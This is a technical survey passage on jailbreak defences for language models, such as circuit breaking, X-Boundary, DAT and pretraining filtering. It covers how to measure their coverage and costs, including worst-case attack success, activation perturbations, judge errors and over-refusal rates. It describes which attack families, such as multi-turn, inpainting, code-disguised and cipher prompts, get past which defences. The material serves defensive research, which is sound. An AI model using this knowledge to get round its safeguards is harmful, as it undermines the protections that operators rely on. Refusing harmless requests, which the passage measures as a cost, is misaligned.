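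To find out why, they studied five successful conversations they had conducted by hand. Their method comes close to testing the bet directly. They kept the words of the final harmful reply fixed, varied how much of the conversation came before it, and recorded the activations at the reply's tokens. They then classified those activations as harmful or benign, using probes trained on Zou and colleagues' harmful and retain sets. The probes were right 99.9% of the time on new single-turn examples from the circuit-breaker model.

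The probes usually classified fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful when more of the conversation preceded it. In four of the five cases, the largest drop came between one turn and two. With the full conversation included, the reply's activations were closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones. Replacing the conversation with a direct request substantially raised the share of tokens classified as harmful in every case. So the same words can produce different activations, and the approximation $h_t(x',\tilde y)\approx h_t(x,\tilde y)$ fails for this attack.

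Putting the whole conversation into a single message gave nearly identical results, so the effect comes from the content of the earlier text, not its division into turns. In some conversations the model's own previous replies contributed to the effect. Blocking the final reply from attending to them made more of that reply's tokens look harmful.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may respond to some other difference between the conversations and the training examples rather than to the model's representation of harmfulness. A probe trained only on single-turn text could easily misjudge a long conversation.

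Later evidence makes this doubt more serious. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three kinds of multi-turn attack on Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B. They computed harmfulness directions from the final turns of attacks and of harmless conversations. These directions separated the two better as the conversations went on, and removing the earlier turns generally made the separation worse. The models' internal states apparently contained more evidence of harm late in an attack. However, the harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with the researchers' stand-in for refusal, a direction that distinguished failed attacks from successful ones.

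Bullwinkel and colleagues used probes trained on single-turn examples to examine the reply, while Husieva and Alvarez looked mainly at the end of the user's message, along directions computed from conversations. Both results would follow if the model represents harm in long conversations in a way that a probe or circuit breaker trained on single turns does not learn to recognise. In that case the information is still present in the model, and adding conversations to the harmful set should help. The set may need several kinds of conversation, because the directions for the three attacks had only low to moderate cosine similarity.

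### Separating harmful from borderline states

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added conversations to the harmful set used for circuit breaking. The resulting models resisted multi-turn attacks much better but refused many more harmless requests. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in stages to see what each addition did. ActorAttack is a multi-turn attack, like Crescendo, that approaches its goal through a network of related topics. XSTest and PHTest measure over-refusal.

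| Training | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Refused on XSTest | Refused on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 62.0% | 6.0% | 5.6% |
| Circuit breaking, single-turn data | 63.0% | 30.0% | 9.2% | 14.7% |
| With multi-turn data added | 15.5% | 12.0% | 20.4% | 43.7% |
| With borderline harmless data added | 15.5% | 16.0% | 18.0% | 25.0% |
| With a separation loss added (X-Boundary) | 17.5% | 16.0% | 10.4% | 15.0% |

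The multi-turn data came from the same research as ActorAttack, so the large drop in the ActorAttack column is not evidence of protection against a held-out attack. The drop from 30% to 12% on Crescendo is better evidence that training on one kind of conversation helps with another.

Lu and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to harmful and benign states lying close together. A question about the health effects of an illegal drug shares much of its content with a request to make it, so rerouting the states for the request also disturbs those for the question. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) makes the same criticism of the original losses, which move harmful activations away from their old positions and hold benign ones in place but do nothing to keep the two groups apart.

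X-Boundary adds a loss for this purpose. If $x^r$ is a refusal of a harmful request and $x^b$ is a borderline harmless request with a helpful answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_\theta(x^r),\,h_0(x^b))\big).$$

It uses refusals in place of harmful replies because Lu and colleagues expect the other losses to move most harmful states towards refusal states. Keeping refusal states away from those of borderline answers should then keep the rerouted harmful states away from borderline answers too. But the retain set also contains refusals, so one loss holds their activations in place while another pushes them in a new direction. The result is a compromise that depends on the weights of the two losses.

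The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of the separation loss, which cut refusals on both tests by about two fifths and raised ActorAttack's success rate by only two points. Adding more borderline data without the separation loss also reduced over-refusal, but multi-turn attacks then succeeded much more often. On Llama-3 8B, X-Boundary and circuit breaking with multi-turn data both held ActorAttack's success rate to 16.5%, while average over-refusal on four tests was 14.8% for X-Boundary and 34.8% for circuit breaking. One of the four, OR-Bench, comes from the same source as X-Boundary's borderline training prompts, but the other three showed the same pattern.

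The contrastive paper extends circuit breaking with a triplet loss, which compares each activation with two others. The loss pushes a new harmful activation away from the old one and towards a chosen target, and keeps a new benign activation near the old one and away from a chosen harmful example. Circuit breaking is a special case that omits some of these terms.

Rerouting worked less well on models that write out their reasoning. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, circuit breaking lowered ActorAttack's success rate only from 83.5% to 77.5%, while X-Boundary lowered it to 34.0%. Lu and colleagues suggest that such models represent text differently. Layers and settings chosen for an ordinary chat model may therefore not work on a reasoning model.

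### Comparison with filtering pretraining data

A jailbreak cannot extract harmful knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering out biology text that could help someone build a weapon. The stronger filter removed between 8% and 9% of documents in pretraining and a slightly larger share in a final training phase. They also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, both alone and with latent adversarial training, and measured how well each model answered questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge.

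The two kinds of circuit breaking performed similarly overall, though adding latent perturbations tended to help against some attacks on the input. Neither filtering nor circuit breaking was better in every test.

| Test | More effective defence |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Circuit breaking, slightly |
| Questions scored without showing the choices | Filtering, slightly |
| 16 worked examples in the prompt | Circuit breaking |
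| Optimised text in the prompt | Filtering, on average |
| Optimised changes to activations | Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training if choices are shown, otherwise filtering |
| Fine-tuning on dangerous biology | Filtering |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary text | Filtering |
| Prompt that contains the answer | Circuit breaking |

The differences were greatest for fine-tuning. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, which were not chosen to undo it. One would expect this if rerouting blocks knowledge that remains in the weights. The result also means someone who adapts an open model for an innocent purpose may remove the protection by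 accident.

Circuit breaking worked better than filtering when the prompt supplied the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models could answer from the abstract, while models with circuit breakers often could not. This matters for any model that can search the web, because a search can retrieve the missing knowledge.

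The scores may exaggerate how much usable ability the attacks recovered from circuit-broken models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* points out that rerouting mainly corrupts text as the model writes it. A test that reads off a single answer letter does not trigger that effect, so a model might choose the right letter and still be unable to explain the procedure. The models in *Deep Ignorance* also had no instruction training, so the study compares ways of suppressing knowledge and does not measure refusal.

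Filtering is not a general substitute for refusal training either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which require no special knowledge. Earlier studies that filtered toxic text sometimes produced models easier to jailbreak. Filtering also has to happen before or during pretraining, so a developer who starts from someone else's finished model cannot use it.

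Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best results overall. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to worked examples in the prompt and to changes in activations, with similar performance on the other tests. But no defence or combination of defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned a model on dangerous biology and then put the answer in the prompt.

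## Measuring how much coverage was gained

A defence can stop one attack but protect against few others, so researchers measure how far its protection extends. They can test attacks that the developer did not train on (held-out attacks), perturb the model's activations directly, or compare the jailbreak activations that a training method simulates with those that real jailbreaks produce. Held-out attacks come closest to what users can do, because they work through prompts. The other two methods can help explain why a defence succeeds or fails, but they don't show how often a user could get a harmful answer.

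### Average and worst-case success

Hu and colleagues compared DAT with several other defences on Llama-3 8B, using five attacks and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. In the table, "Embedding" means training only on embedding perturbations, and "Generated" means training only on the diffusion model's prompts. The second-to-last row averages the five success rates above it.

| Attack | Original | Embedding | Latent adversarial training | Circuit breaker | MixAT | Generated | DAT |
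|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 39% | 4% | 9% | 3% | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Prompts refined by another model | 30% | 13% | 15% | 9% | 3% | 13% | 8% |
| Character edits | 99% | 0% | 0% | 56% | 2% | 88% | 0% |
| Plain request, repeated | 33% | 0% | 1% | 13% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Inpainting | 98% | 88% | 94% | 92% | 77% | 23% | 32% |
| Average | 60% | 21% | 24% | 35% | 17% | 30% | 10% |
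| At least one attack | 100% | 88% | 94% | 94% | 77% | 88% | 36% |

For latent adversarial training, the average is (9 + 15 + 0 + 1 + 94)/5, or about 24%, but at least one attack got a harmful answer on 94 of the 100 requests. For DAT, the average is 10% and the worst-case figure is 36%. The average describes an attacker who picks one of the five attacks at random and gives up if it fails, whereas a real attacker can try all five. The average also depends on how many weak attacks the tester includes. Adding a sixth attack that never worked would lower the average for latent adversarial training to 20% without making the model any safer.

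Worst-case scoring, which Hu and colleagues modelled on a measure in *MixAT*, avoids this problem. If $p_a$ is the share of requests that attack $a$ breaks, the share that at least one attack breaks must satisfy

$$\max_a p_a \;\le\; p_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\ \sum_a p_a\Big).$$

For DAT, these limits are 32% and 50%. The actual figure is 36%, so the other attacks broke only four requests that inpainting did not. For latent adversarial training, the worst-case figure equals the inpainting rate, so the other four attacks broke no additional requests.

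The worst-case row is further evidence that wider data and perturbations cover different failures. Training on embedding perturbations alone left 88% of requests open to at least one attack, as did training on generated prompts alone, but training on both left only 36% open. The averages don't show this, and they make perturbations look like the better choice (21%, against 30% for generated prompts).

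The worst-case figure is an upper bound on robustness to attacks in general, because adding an attack can only reveal more failures. Hu and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on robustness, but it is lower only than the robustness to each single attack in the set.

The choice of attacks matters even more for the ranking, because inpainting is not a held-out attack for DAT. Over the other four attacks, the average is 4.5% for DAT, 4.3% for embedding perturbations alone and 2.5% for MixAT, though this version of MixAT was itself trained on optimised suffixes. DAT fixed a serious weakness that the other methods did not, including on Qwen2.5-14B, where its worst-case figure was 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT. But the table offers little evidence that DAT protects better than the other methods against attacks it did not train on.

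### How the number of tries changes the rate

Hu and colleagues counted an attack on a request as successful if any attempt drew a reply that StrongREJECT scored above 0.5 out of 1. They sent each plain request 1,000 times, made 1,000 altered copies for the character-edit attack, and used 1,024 prompts for inpainting. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

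$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

Nguyen and colleagues point out that when each attempt has a 1% chance of success ($p$), the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is about 60%. With 1,000 attempts, a $p$ of only 0.07% is enough to make at least one success as likely as not. A model can therefore refuse nearly every individual prompt and still have a worst-case rate of 94%.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested this directly by sending 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama-2-7B. With one reply per request, a judge that followed StrongREJECT's scoring guide found no harmful answers. With 100 replies per request, it found at least one for half of the requests. They suggest that safety training often makes harmful answers improbable without ruling them out, which matters because an attacker can easily repeat a request.

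Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks one safe reply in 1,000 as harmful, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 safe replies to a request. The measured attack success rate would then be about 63% for a model that never gave a harmful answer. Checking the judge on single replies does not rule this out.

Errors can also go the other way if the judge refuses to score a reply. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judging model refused to score 240 of 8,003 replies. None of the 240 was a refusal by the tested model, and they were about as long as the replies the judge did score. Counting them as safe would have lowered the attack success rate by 7 to 9 points for each defence.

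Even a single named attack has many versions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested three sets of instructions for an attack in which another model refines the prompt. The best set succeeded on 69% of requests to Mistral-7B, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. The paper recommends that researchers report results for as many versions as is practical.

Changing the test conditions can also reverse how two attacks rank. On Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues found that repeated rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and a fictional-scenario attack on 32%. When they limited each attack to five replies per request, rewriting fell 50 percentage points behind. They also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

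### Why two comparisons disagree

Chen and colleagues tested a different set of methods against seven attacks. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B as average StrongREJECT scores from 0 to 100, which are not success rates. The last row averages the seven scores.

| Attack | Original | Latent adversarial training | ReFAT | DeepRefusal | DAT | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes | 49.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
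| Prompts refined by another model | 34.3 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| Prompts evolved by automatic search | 38.8 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Mutated jailbreak templates | 25.7 | 7.6 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Prompts generated from examples | 18.3 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| Translation | 15.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Requests disguised as code | 23.3 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 6.3 |
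| Average | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 4.1 |

Only the target-free method did much against requests disguised as code. The older methods' average of about 9 obscures their weakness against these requests.

Both papers tested latent adversarial training and DAT on Llama-3 8B, but Hu and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two methods. In their test, the worst-case attack success rate was 94% for latent adversarial training and 36% for DAT. Chen and colleagues' seven scores average 6.6 and 6.3, respectively. The methods were close on optimised suffixes, the only attack tested in both papers, which succeeded on 9% and 8% of requests in the first paper and scored 4.5 and 3.3 in the second. Most of the disagreement comes from inpainting, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

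The two papers also summarise results differently. Both use StrongREJECT, but one counts a request as broken after a single bad reply, while the other averages scores. For example, a model might give 1,000 replies to each of 100 requests. If one reply to each of 94 requests scores 80 out of 100 and every other reply scores zero, the first method gives a success rate of 94%, while the second gives an average score of 0.075. An average score is also ambiguous, since a score of 20 could mean that a fifth of the replies were fully harmful or that all of them were slightly harmful.

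The baseline models also differ between the papers. Hu and colleagues used the developers' released models for latent adversarial training, circuit breaking and MixAT, so differences in training data may account for part of DAT's lead. Chen and colleagues used the same base model and adapter settings for every method, which makes their comparison more even, though a method can perform worse with settings that were not chosen for it. The groups also drew their training and test requests from different collections.

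None of Chen and colleagues' attacks uses a diffusion model to write prompts, so their table is a fairer test of how DAT generalises. DAT has the lowest average of the four older methods on all three models, but never by more than about one point. The target-free method's lead depends heavily on one attack too, at least on Llama-3 8B. There it averages 4.2 against DAT's 6.3, but without the code attack the averages are 3.5 and 4.2. Neither paper tests the target-free method against inpainting, so it is unclear which of the two methods covers more.

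An attack held out of the training data can still influence a defence if researchers use it to choose the defence's settings, as happened with circuit breakers. Chen and colleagues may have chosen their perturbation strength and number of directions this way.

Held-out attacks can also share techniques with the attacks used in training. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* analysed 32 attack papers published over two years and compiled a dictionary of the basic techniques they used. It found that later attacks were largely new combinations of earlier techniques. A defence trained on role-play might therefore do well against a "new" attack that combines role-play with something else. Developers can benefit from this overlap by training on combinations of known techniques, but it makes success on a held-out attack weaker evidence of protection against attacks that use unfamiliar techniques. A stricter test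 would hold out every attack that uses a particular technique.

### Probing activations directly

Prompt attacks test only the internal states that their prompts produce. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, instead added random vectors to activations and checked whether models still refused. They used the first 100 harmful requests in AdvBench and perturbed every layer of each model, one at a time.

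They first rescale each random vector $\delta$ to have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across its entries as the activation $h$:

$$\delta' = \mu(h) + \frac{\delta-\mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(h), \qquad h' = h+\delta' .$$

The rescaling keeps Llama models from producing nonsense, but it also makes $\delta'$ exactly as long as $h$. For example, if $h$ is (3, −1, 1, −3) and $\delta'$ is (1, 3, −3, −1), both have length 4.47. Their sum, (4, 2, −2, −4), has length 6.32 and points 45 degrees away from $h$. In thousands of dimensions, random vectors are usually close to perpendicular to the activation, so a turn of roughly 45 degrees is typical when the mean is small. A change as long as the activation itself is large and almost surely leads to a steering-only state, although the paper calls its perturbations minor.

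Let $A_i^{(l)}$ be 1 if perturbing layer $l$ makes the model give a harmful answer to request $i$, and 0 otherwise. With $N$ requests, the success rate at layer $l$ is

$$\mathrm{LASR}(l)=\frac1N\sum_i A_i^{(l)} .$$

Gu and colleagues then report two summary figures:

$$\mathrm{PASR}=\max_l \mathrm{LASR}(l), \qquad \mathrm{MASR}=\frac1N\sum_i \max_l A_i^{(l)} .$$

PASR is the perturbation's success rate at the single layer where it works most often. MASR is the share of requests for which the perturbation works at any layer, even if that layer differs between requests. Suppose there are four requests and three layers, and the perturbation works on a different single request at each layer. The success rate at every layer is 25%, so PASR is 25%, but MASR is 75% because the perturbation works on three of the four requests.

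| Model | Layers | No perturbation | Worst layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 32 | 49% | 66% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40 | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 11% | 33% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 48 | 7% | 43% | 93% |

Without perturbation, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B is much safer than the base model, which has had no safety training. Under perturbation, the any-layer rate is 92% for the instruction-tuned model and 98% for the base model. Gu and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests overestimate how robust safety training is.

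### Why the any-layer rate is so high

The any-layer rate counts a failure at any layer, so it rises with the number of layers tested, just as an attack's success rate rises with repeated prompts. If each of 32 layers had an independent 10% chance of failing, the any-layer rate would be 97%. This effect helps reconcile Gu and colleagues' results with those in *The Rogue Scalpel*, where steering in random directions raised harmful compliance from 0% to only 1% to 13%. With 32 independent attempts, per-layer rates of 1% and 13% would give any-layer rates of 28% and 99%.

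In practice, the layers are not independent. Gu and colleagues found that a request that fails at one layer tends to fail at many others, so the any-layer rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts. It can still be much higher than the rate at the worst single layer. On their Arabic test set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 32% of requests without perturbation and 36% with perturbation at the worst layer, but 97% of requests got a harmful answer with perturbation at at least one layer.

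The judge's errors can also inflate the any-layer rate. Gu and colleagues used QwQ-32B, which agreed with human labels 79% of the time on 100 replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They don't report how many of its errors were false alarms. If it wrongly flagged just 5% of safe replies, independently at each layer, a perfectly safe model with 32 layers would have an any-layer rate of 81%, and one with 80 layers would have a rate of 98%. Any-layer rates are therefore hard to compare between models of different depths, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama may be more robust than its 77% rate makes it appear.

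Choosing the worst layer also inflates the result, though less. Suppose all 32 layers had the same true failure rate of 35%. If each were tested on 100 requests and the errors were independent across layers, the highest measured rate would average about 45%. It is fairer to find the worst layer on half of the requests and report its failure rate on the other half.

Results also depend on which random vector the researchers draw. Gu and colleagues tried three random seeds on Llama-3.1-8B.

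| Seed | Base model, worst layer | Instruct model, worst layer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 66% | 42% |
| 45 | 60% | 56% |
| 48 | 55% | 65% |

Instruction tuning looks like a clear improvement with the first seed but harmful with the third. Gu and colleagues reasonably fixed the seed at 42 in their other experiments to make them reproducible, but a developer comparing a model before and after training needs an average over many seeds. Directions chosen with the model's gradients are harder to resist than random ones, and in a separate comparison they raised the worst-layer rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 41% to 82%.

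A measure that avoids judges is the negative log-likelihood of the model's original refusal $y$ to a request $x$,

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token. Gu and colleagues found that perturbations raised this value sharply, so the original refusals became less likely. The measure can detect a weakening refusal before the model begins to comply. It also rises when the model switches to a differently worded refusal or to nonsense, so it can't replace reading the replies.

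An any-layer rate describes a real threat only if the weights are open, because an attacker can then try each layer and keep the worst reply. With open or closed weights, the probe is most useful for comparing a model before and after training, using the same vectors, sizes and reply length in both tests.

Gu and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning them to keep their original safe replies under random perturbation. The worst-layer rate fell from 60% to 28% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but only from 35% to 30% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the training could change which layer was weakest. They tested the fine-tuned models on more random perturbations and on general ability, but not on jailbreak prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain extends to them.

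### Comparing simulated and real jailbreaks

Training on simulated jailbreaks should work better when the simulated activations resemble real ones. *Steering Beyond the Support* measured this resemblance while training a steering defence. The method simulates jailbroken activations by starting from those of plain harmful requests and moving along directions found without jailbreak examples. It then keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a separate mechanism to push such activations back to where the model refuses, while leaving harmless ones mostly unchanged.

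The work responds to an earlier defence's failure on kinds of jailbreak it wasn't trained on. According to PaperNotes' summary of the paper, *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026), AlphaSteer, a steering defence by Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), lowered the scores of the jailbreak families it was trained on to between 1.8 and 8.4 on Mistral-7B. Other families still scored above 30.

The summary gives the coverage measure as the share of an activation's squared length that lies within the subspace of a family $a$ of real jailbreaks:

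$$\mathrm{Cov}_a(h) = \frac{\lVert P_a h\rVert^2}{\lVert h\rVert^2}.$$

$P_a$ projects onto the main directions in which that family's activations vary, which the researchers find by principal component analysis. During training, the simulated activations increasingly overlapped with the subspaces of all six families tested, and average attack scores fell. The greater overlap may have lowered the scores, but many quantities change steadily during training, and any two of them will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

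A comparison of training methods provides better evidence. When the researchers searched for activations that led to a fixed compliant opening, coverage stopped rising early and attack scores leveled off at a higher value. Without adversarial training, coverage hardly changed and attack scores fell only slightly. More varied simulation was thus associated with better coverage and better protection, but the methods also differed in other ways that could have affected protection directly.

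According to the summary, the researchers projected simulated activations onto the subspace of real ones. This measures how much of the simulation is realistic, but not how much of the real variation it includes. Suppose real jailbreaks vary along the first two of three coordinates, and every simulated activation is (2, 0, 0). Coverage is 100% because the simulated activations lie entirely within the real subspace, even though they never vary along the second coordinate. Now project a real jailbreak at (1, 3, 0) onto the only direction the simulation uses. That direction captures 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of the jailbreak's squared length. A developer needs this reverse projection to find which jailbreaks the training has missed.

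Any overlap figure also needs a baseline. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has on average 10% of its squared length in a 410-dimensional subspace and all of it in the full space, so coverage can rise simply because the researcher keeps more dimensions. Activations tend to share a large common component. If most of them resemble (10, 1, 1), a subspace containing only the first coordinate captures 98% of their squared length, whether the prompts are harmful or harmless. Subtracting the average activation and computing the same figure for harmless prompts would show how much of the overlap is specific to jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues found that different jailbreaks push activations in related directions, so rising overlap with six families may partly reflect one shared change rather than six independent ones.

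A subspace also poorly describes the region where jailbreak activations lie. The subspace extends indefinitely, so an activation far from any real jailbreak can have full coverage, and $h$ and $-h$ always score the same. High overlap doesn't show that the model refuses in the covered states. The measure is most useful for explaining attack results and finding attack families that the simulation misses.

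Against those attacks, the defence did about as well as the strongest earlier defences. The average StrongREJECT score on Llama-3 8B fell from 14.9 to 4.0, compared with 3.9 for circuit breaking, and on Mistral-7B from 59.7 to 5.3, compared with 5.4. The paper's abstract reports attack success rates mostly below 5%, but this figure may also refer to average scores, like the results in the summary, rather than the share of requests for which an attack succeeded.

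Attacks adapted to the defence scored higher. On Mistral-7B, optimised suffixes scored 7.1 in the standard test, 12.6 when the researchers optimised them against the defended model, and 15.5 when they also optimised them to weaken the steering. All three scores are far below the undefended model's 63.3. According to the summary, jailbreaks written in ciphers or other encodings may produce activations that straight-line simulation cannot reach.

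### A test protocol

Nguyen and colleagues recommend defining success explicitly, giving each attack the same number of replies, checking judges, and reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts. This advice and the problems above suggest the following procedure for measuring the coverage a new method adds.

1. Train a control model on the same requests and refusals but without the added prompts or perturbations. Comparing only with the original model would credit the new method with gains that come from ordinary refusal training.
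2. Before choosing any settings, set aside whole kinds of attack. These should include ordinary rewording, translation, code, long conversations and optimised text. List which of them each defence has trained on.
3. Run several versions of each attack with equal numbers of attempts, and include at least one attack that adapts to the defended model.
4. Save every reply and have two judges score the same set. Check a sample by hand, along with every reply that a judge declined to score.
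5. Report the success rate per attempt, per request for each attack, and per request for all attacks together. Report coverage as well.
6. Perturb activations in both models with the same vectors, using several sizes and many seeds. Report the results layer by layer.
7. Measure overlap with real jailbreaks in both directions, with random vectors and harmless prompts as baselines.

Comparing the two models request by request also shows whether the new method has created failures, which the totals alone can't show. Suppose the control refuses 120 of 200 harmful requests in held-out forms and the new model refuses 150, a gain of 15 percentage points. If the new model refuses 38 requests that the control did not, it must also have failed to refuse eight that the control refused.

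The number of requests limits how small a gain the test can detect. With 100 requests, as in Hu and colleagues' comparison, DAT's worst-case rate of 36% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 45%. That is clearly below MixAT's 77%, but the difference between 8% and 4% for optimised suffixes could be due to chance. An attack that fails on all 100 requests could still have a true success rate of about 3%.

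The models in these experiments are small and old compared with those in use in late 2026. Both comparison tables cover only open models from 2023 and 2024 with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues tested a model with 70 billion, but it also dates from 2024. Leading commercial models are now far more capable and usually run behind separate filters, so the success rates and the ranking of methods may not carry over to them. Some attacks do carry over from small models to larger ones. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*, prompts produced by inpainting with LLaDA-8B, the generator that DAT uses, succeeded on 53% of harmful goals against OpenAI's GPT-5, compared with 13% for the next best automated method.

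## What the added coverage costs

Training a model to refuse at more internal states can reduce its knowledge and skill, make it refuse more harmless requests, and take a lot of computing time. These drawbacks need to be measured separately because they do not increase together. In most tests so far, models kept nearly all of their knowledge but refused many more harmless requests.

Researchers measure the first two costs with standard tests.

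- MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, and mostly measures knowledge.
- ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Its Challenge part contains the questions that simple word-matching programs got wrong.
- AlpacaEval gives a model 805 ordinary instructions, and a judge model compares its replies with those of another model. The score is the share of comparisons it wins, so two equally good models each score 50%.
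- XSTest includes 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The score used here is the share that the model answers.
- OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The score is the share that the model refuses, so lower is better.

### Knowledge and skill

The comparison that Hu and colleagues ran on Llama-3 8B shows how differently these tests can respond to the same training.

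| Training added | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 53.0% | 66.0% |
| Embedding perturbations | 63.7% | 52.0% | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 61.9% | 48.5% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breaker | 63.6% | 53.3% | 67.2% |
| MixAT | 61.2% | 51.3% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts | 64.4% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 63.9% | 52.1% | 46.4% |

Latent adversarial training lowered the model's score by 1.9 points on MMLU and 4.5 on ARC-Challenge, but by nearly 22 on XSTest. DAT hardly changed Llama-3's knowledge scores, but it lowered Qwen2.5-14B's from 78.9% to 77.3% on MMLU and from 61.9% to 58.4% on ARC-Challenge.

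Chen and colleagues also found small losses. They trained three models with five methods each, and all 15 trained models scored between 46% and 49% on AlpacaEval. The original models scored exactly 50%, apparently because they are the reference for the comparison. A gap of two or three points could be chance for any one model, but all 15 fell below 50%, so a slight loss of quality is likely.

Their other measure is the average score on ARC-Challenge, GSM8K (a mathematics test) and TruthfulQA (which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions). The average fell by between 0.8 and 5.4 points. The loss on a single test could be larger. If two of the scores stayed the same, a 5.4-point fall in the average would mean a fall of about 16 points on the third.

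Knowledge tests can also miss serious damage. Assogba and colleagues applied latent adversarial training to four models and tested them on MMLU and IFEval, which checks whether replies follow precise instructions, such as a minimum word count.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 68.2% | 58.7% | 84.5% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.3% | 70.5% | 81.1% | 25.7% |
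| Gemma 2 2B | 56.8% | 56.7% | 65.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 72.7% | 80.2% | 76.5% |

Gemma 2 9B lost less than two points on MMLU but more than two thirds of its IFEval score. A model can do well on MMLU just by picking the right letter, but on IFEval it has to write a suitable reply, and it fails if it refuses or produces broken text.

Losses this large probably come less from the method itself than from the training settings, which apparently included no term for preserving ordinary behaviour. Hu and colleagues tested the version of Llama-3 that the method's developers released and found much less damage to MMLU. They did not run IFEval, so they could have missed a similar loss there.

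Assogba and colleagues also scored fluency, which fell from 99.8 to 31.6 out of 100 on the latently trained Llama-3.1. They scored only replies to harmful requests, so the drop is weak evidence about fluency in ordinary conversation. With circuit breakers, fluency was below 4 on three of the four models, as expected, because the method often turns harmful replies into nonsense. MMLU scores with circuit breakers stayed within about one point of the originals.

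None of these three papers tests long reasoning or agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools. The closest test is GSM8K, whose school-level problems need only a few steps, and Chen and colleagues report it only as part of an average. This gap is serious because small failure rates add up over a long task. If a trained model had an independent 1% chance at each step of wrongly refusing or making a fatal mistake, it would finish a 50-step task only about 61% of the time.

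### Refusals of harmless requests

On XSTest, the original Llama-3 8B answered 165 of the 250 harmless requests, and the latently trained version answered 111. The circuit-broken version answered 168, but its training data included XSTest, so this is not a fair test. In Lu and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, circuit breaking more than doubled refusals on PHTest, which was not in the training data.

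Chen and colleagues measured refusals on OR-Bench.

| Training added | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| Latent adversarial training | 38.4% | 21.5% | 4.7% |
| ReFAT | 29.9% | 16.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepRefusal | 32.3% | 18.1% | 3.9% |
| DAT | 27.4% | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| Target-free | 19.5% | 12.5% | 4.2% |

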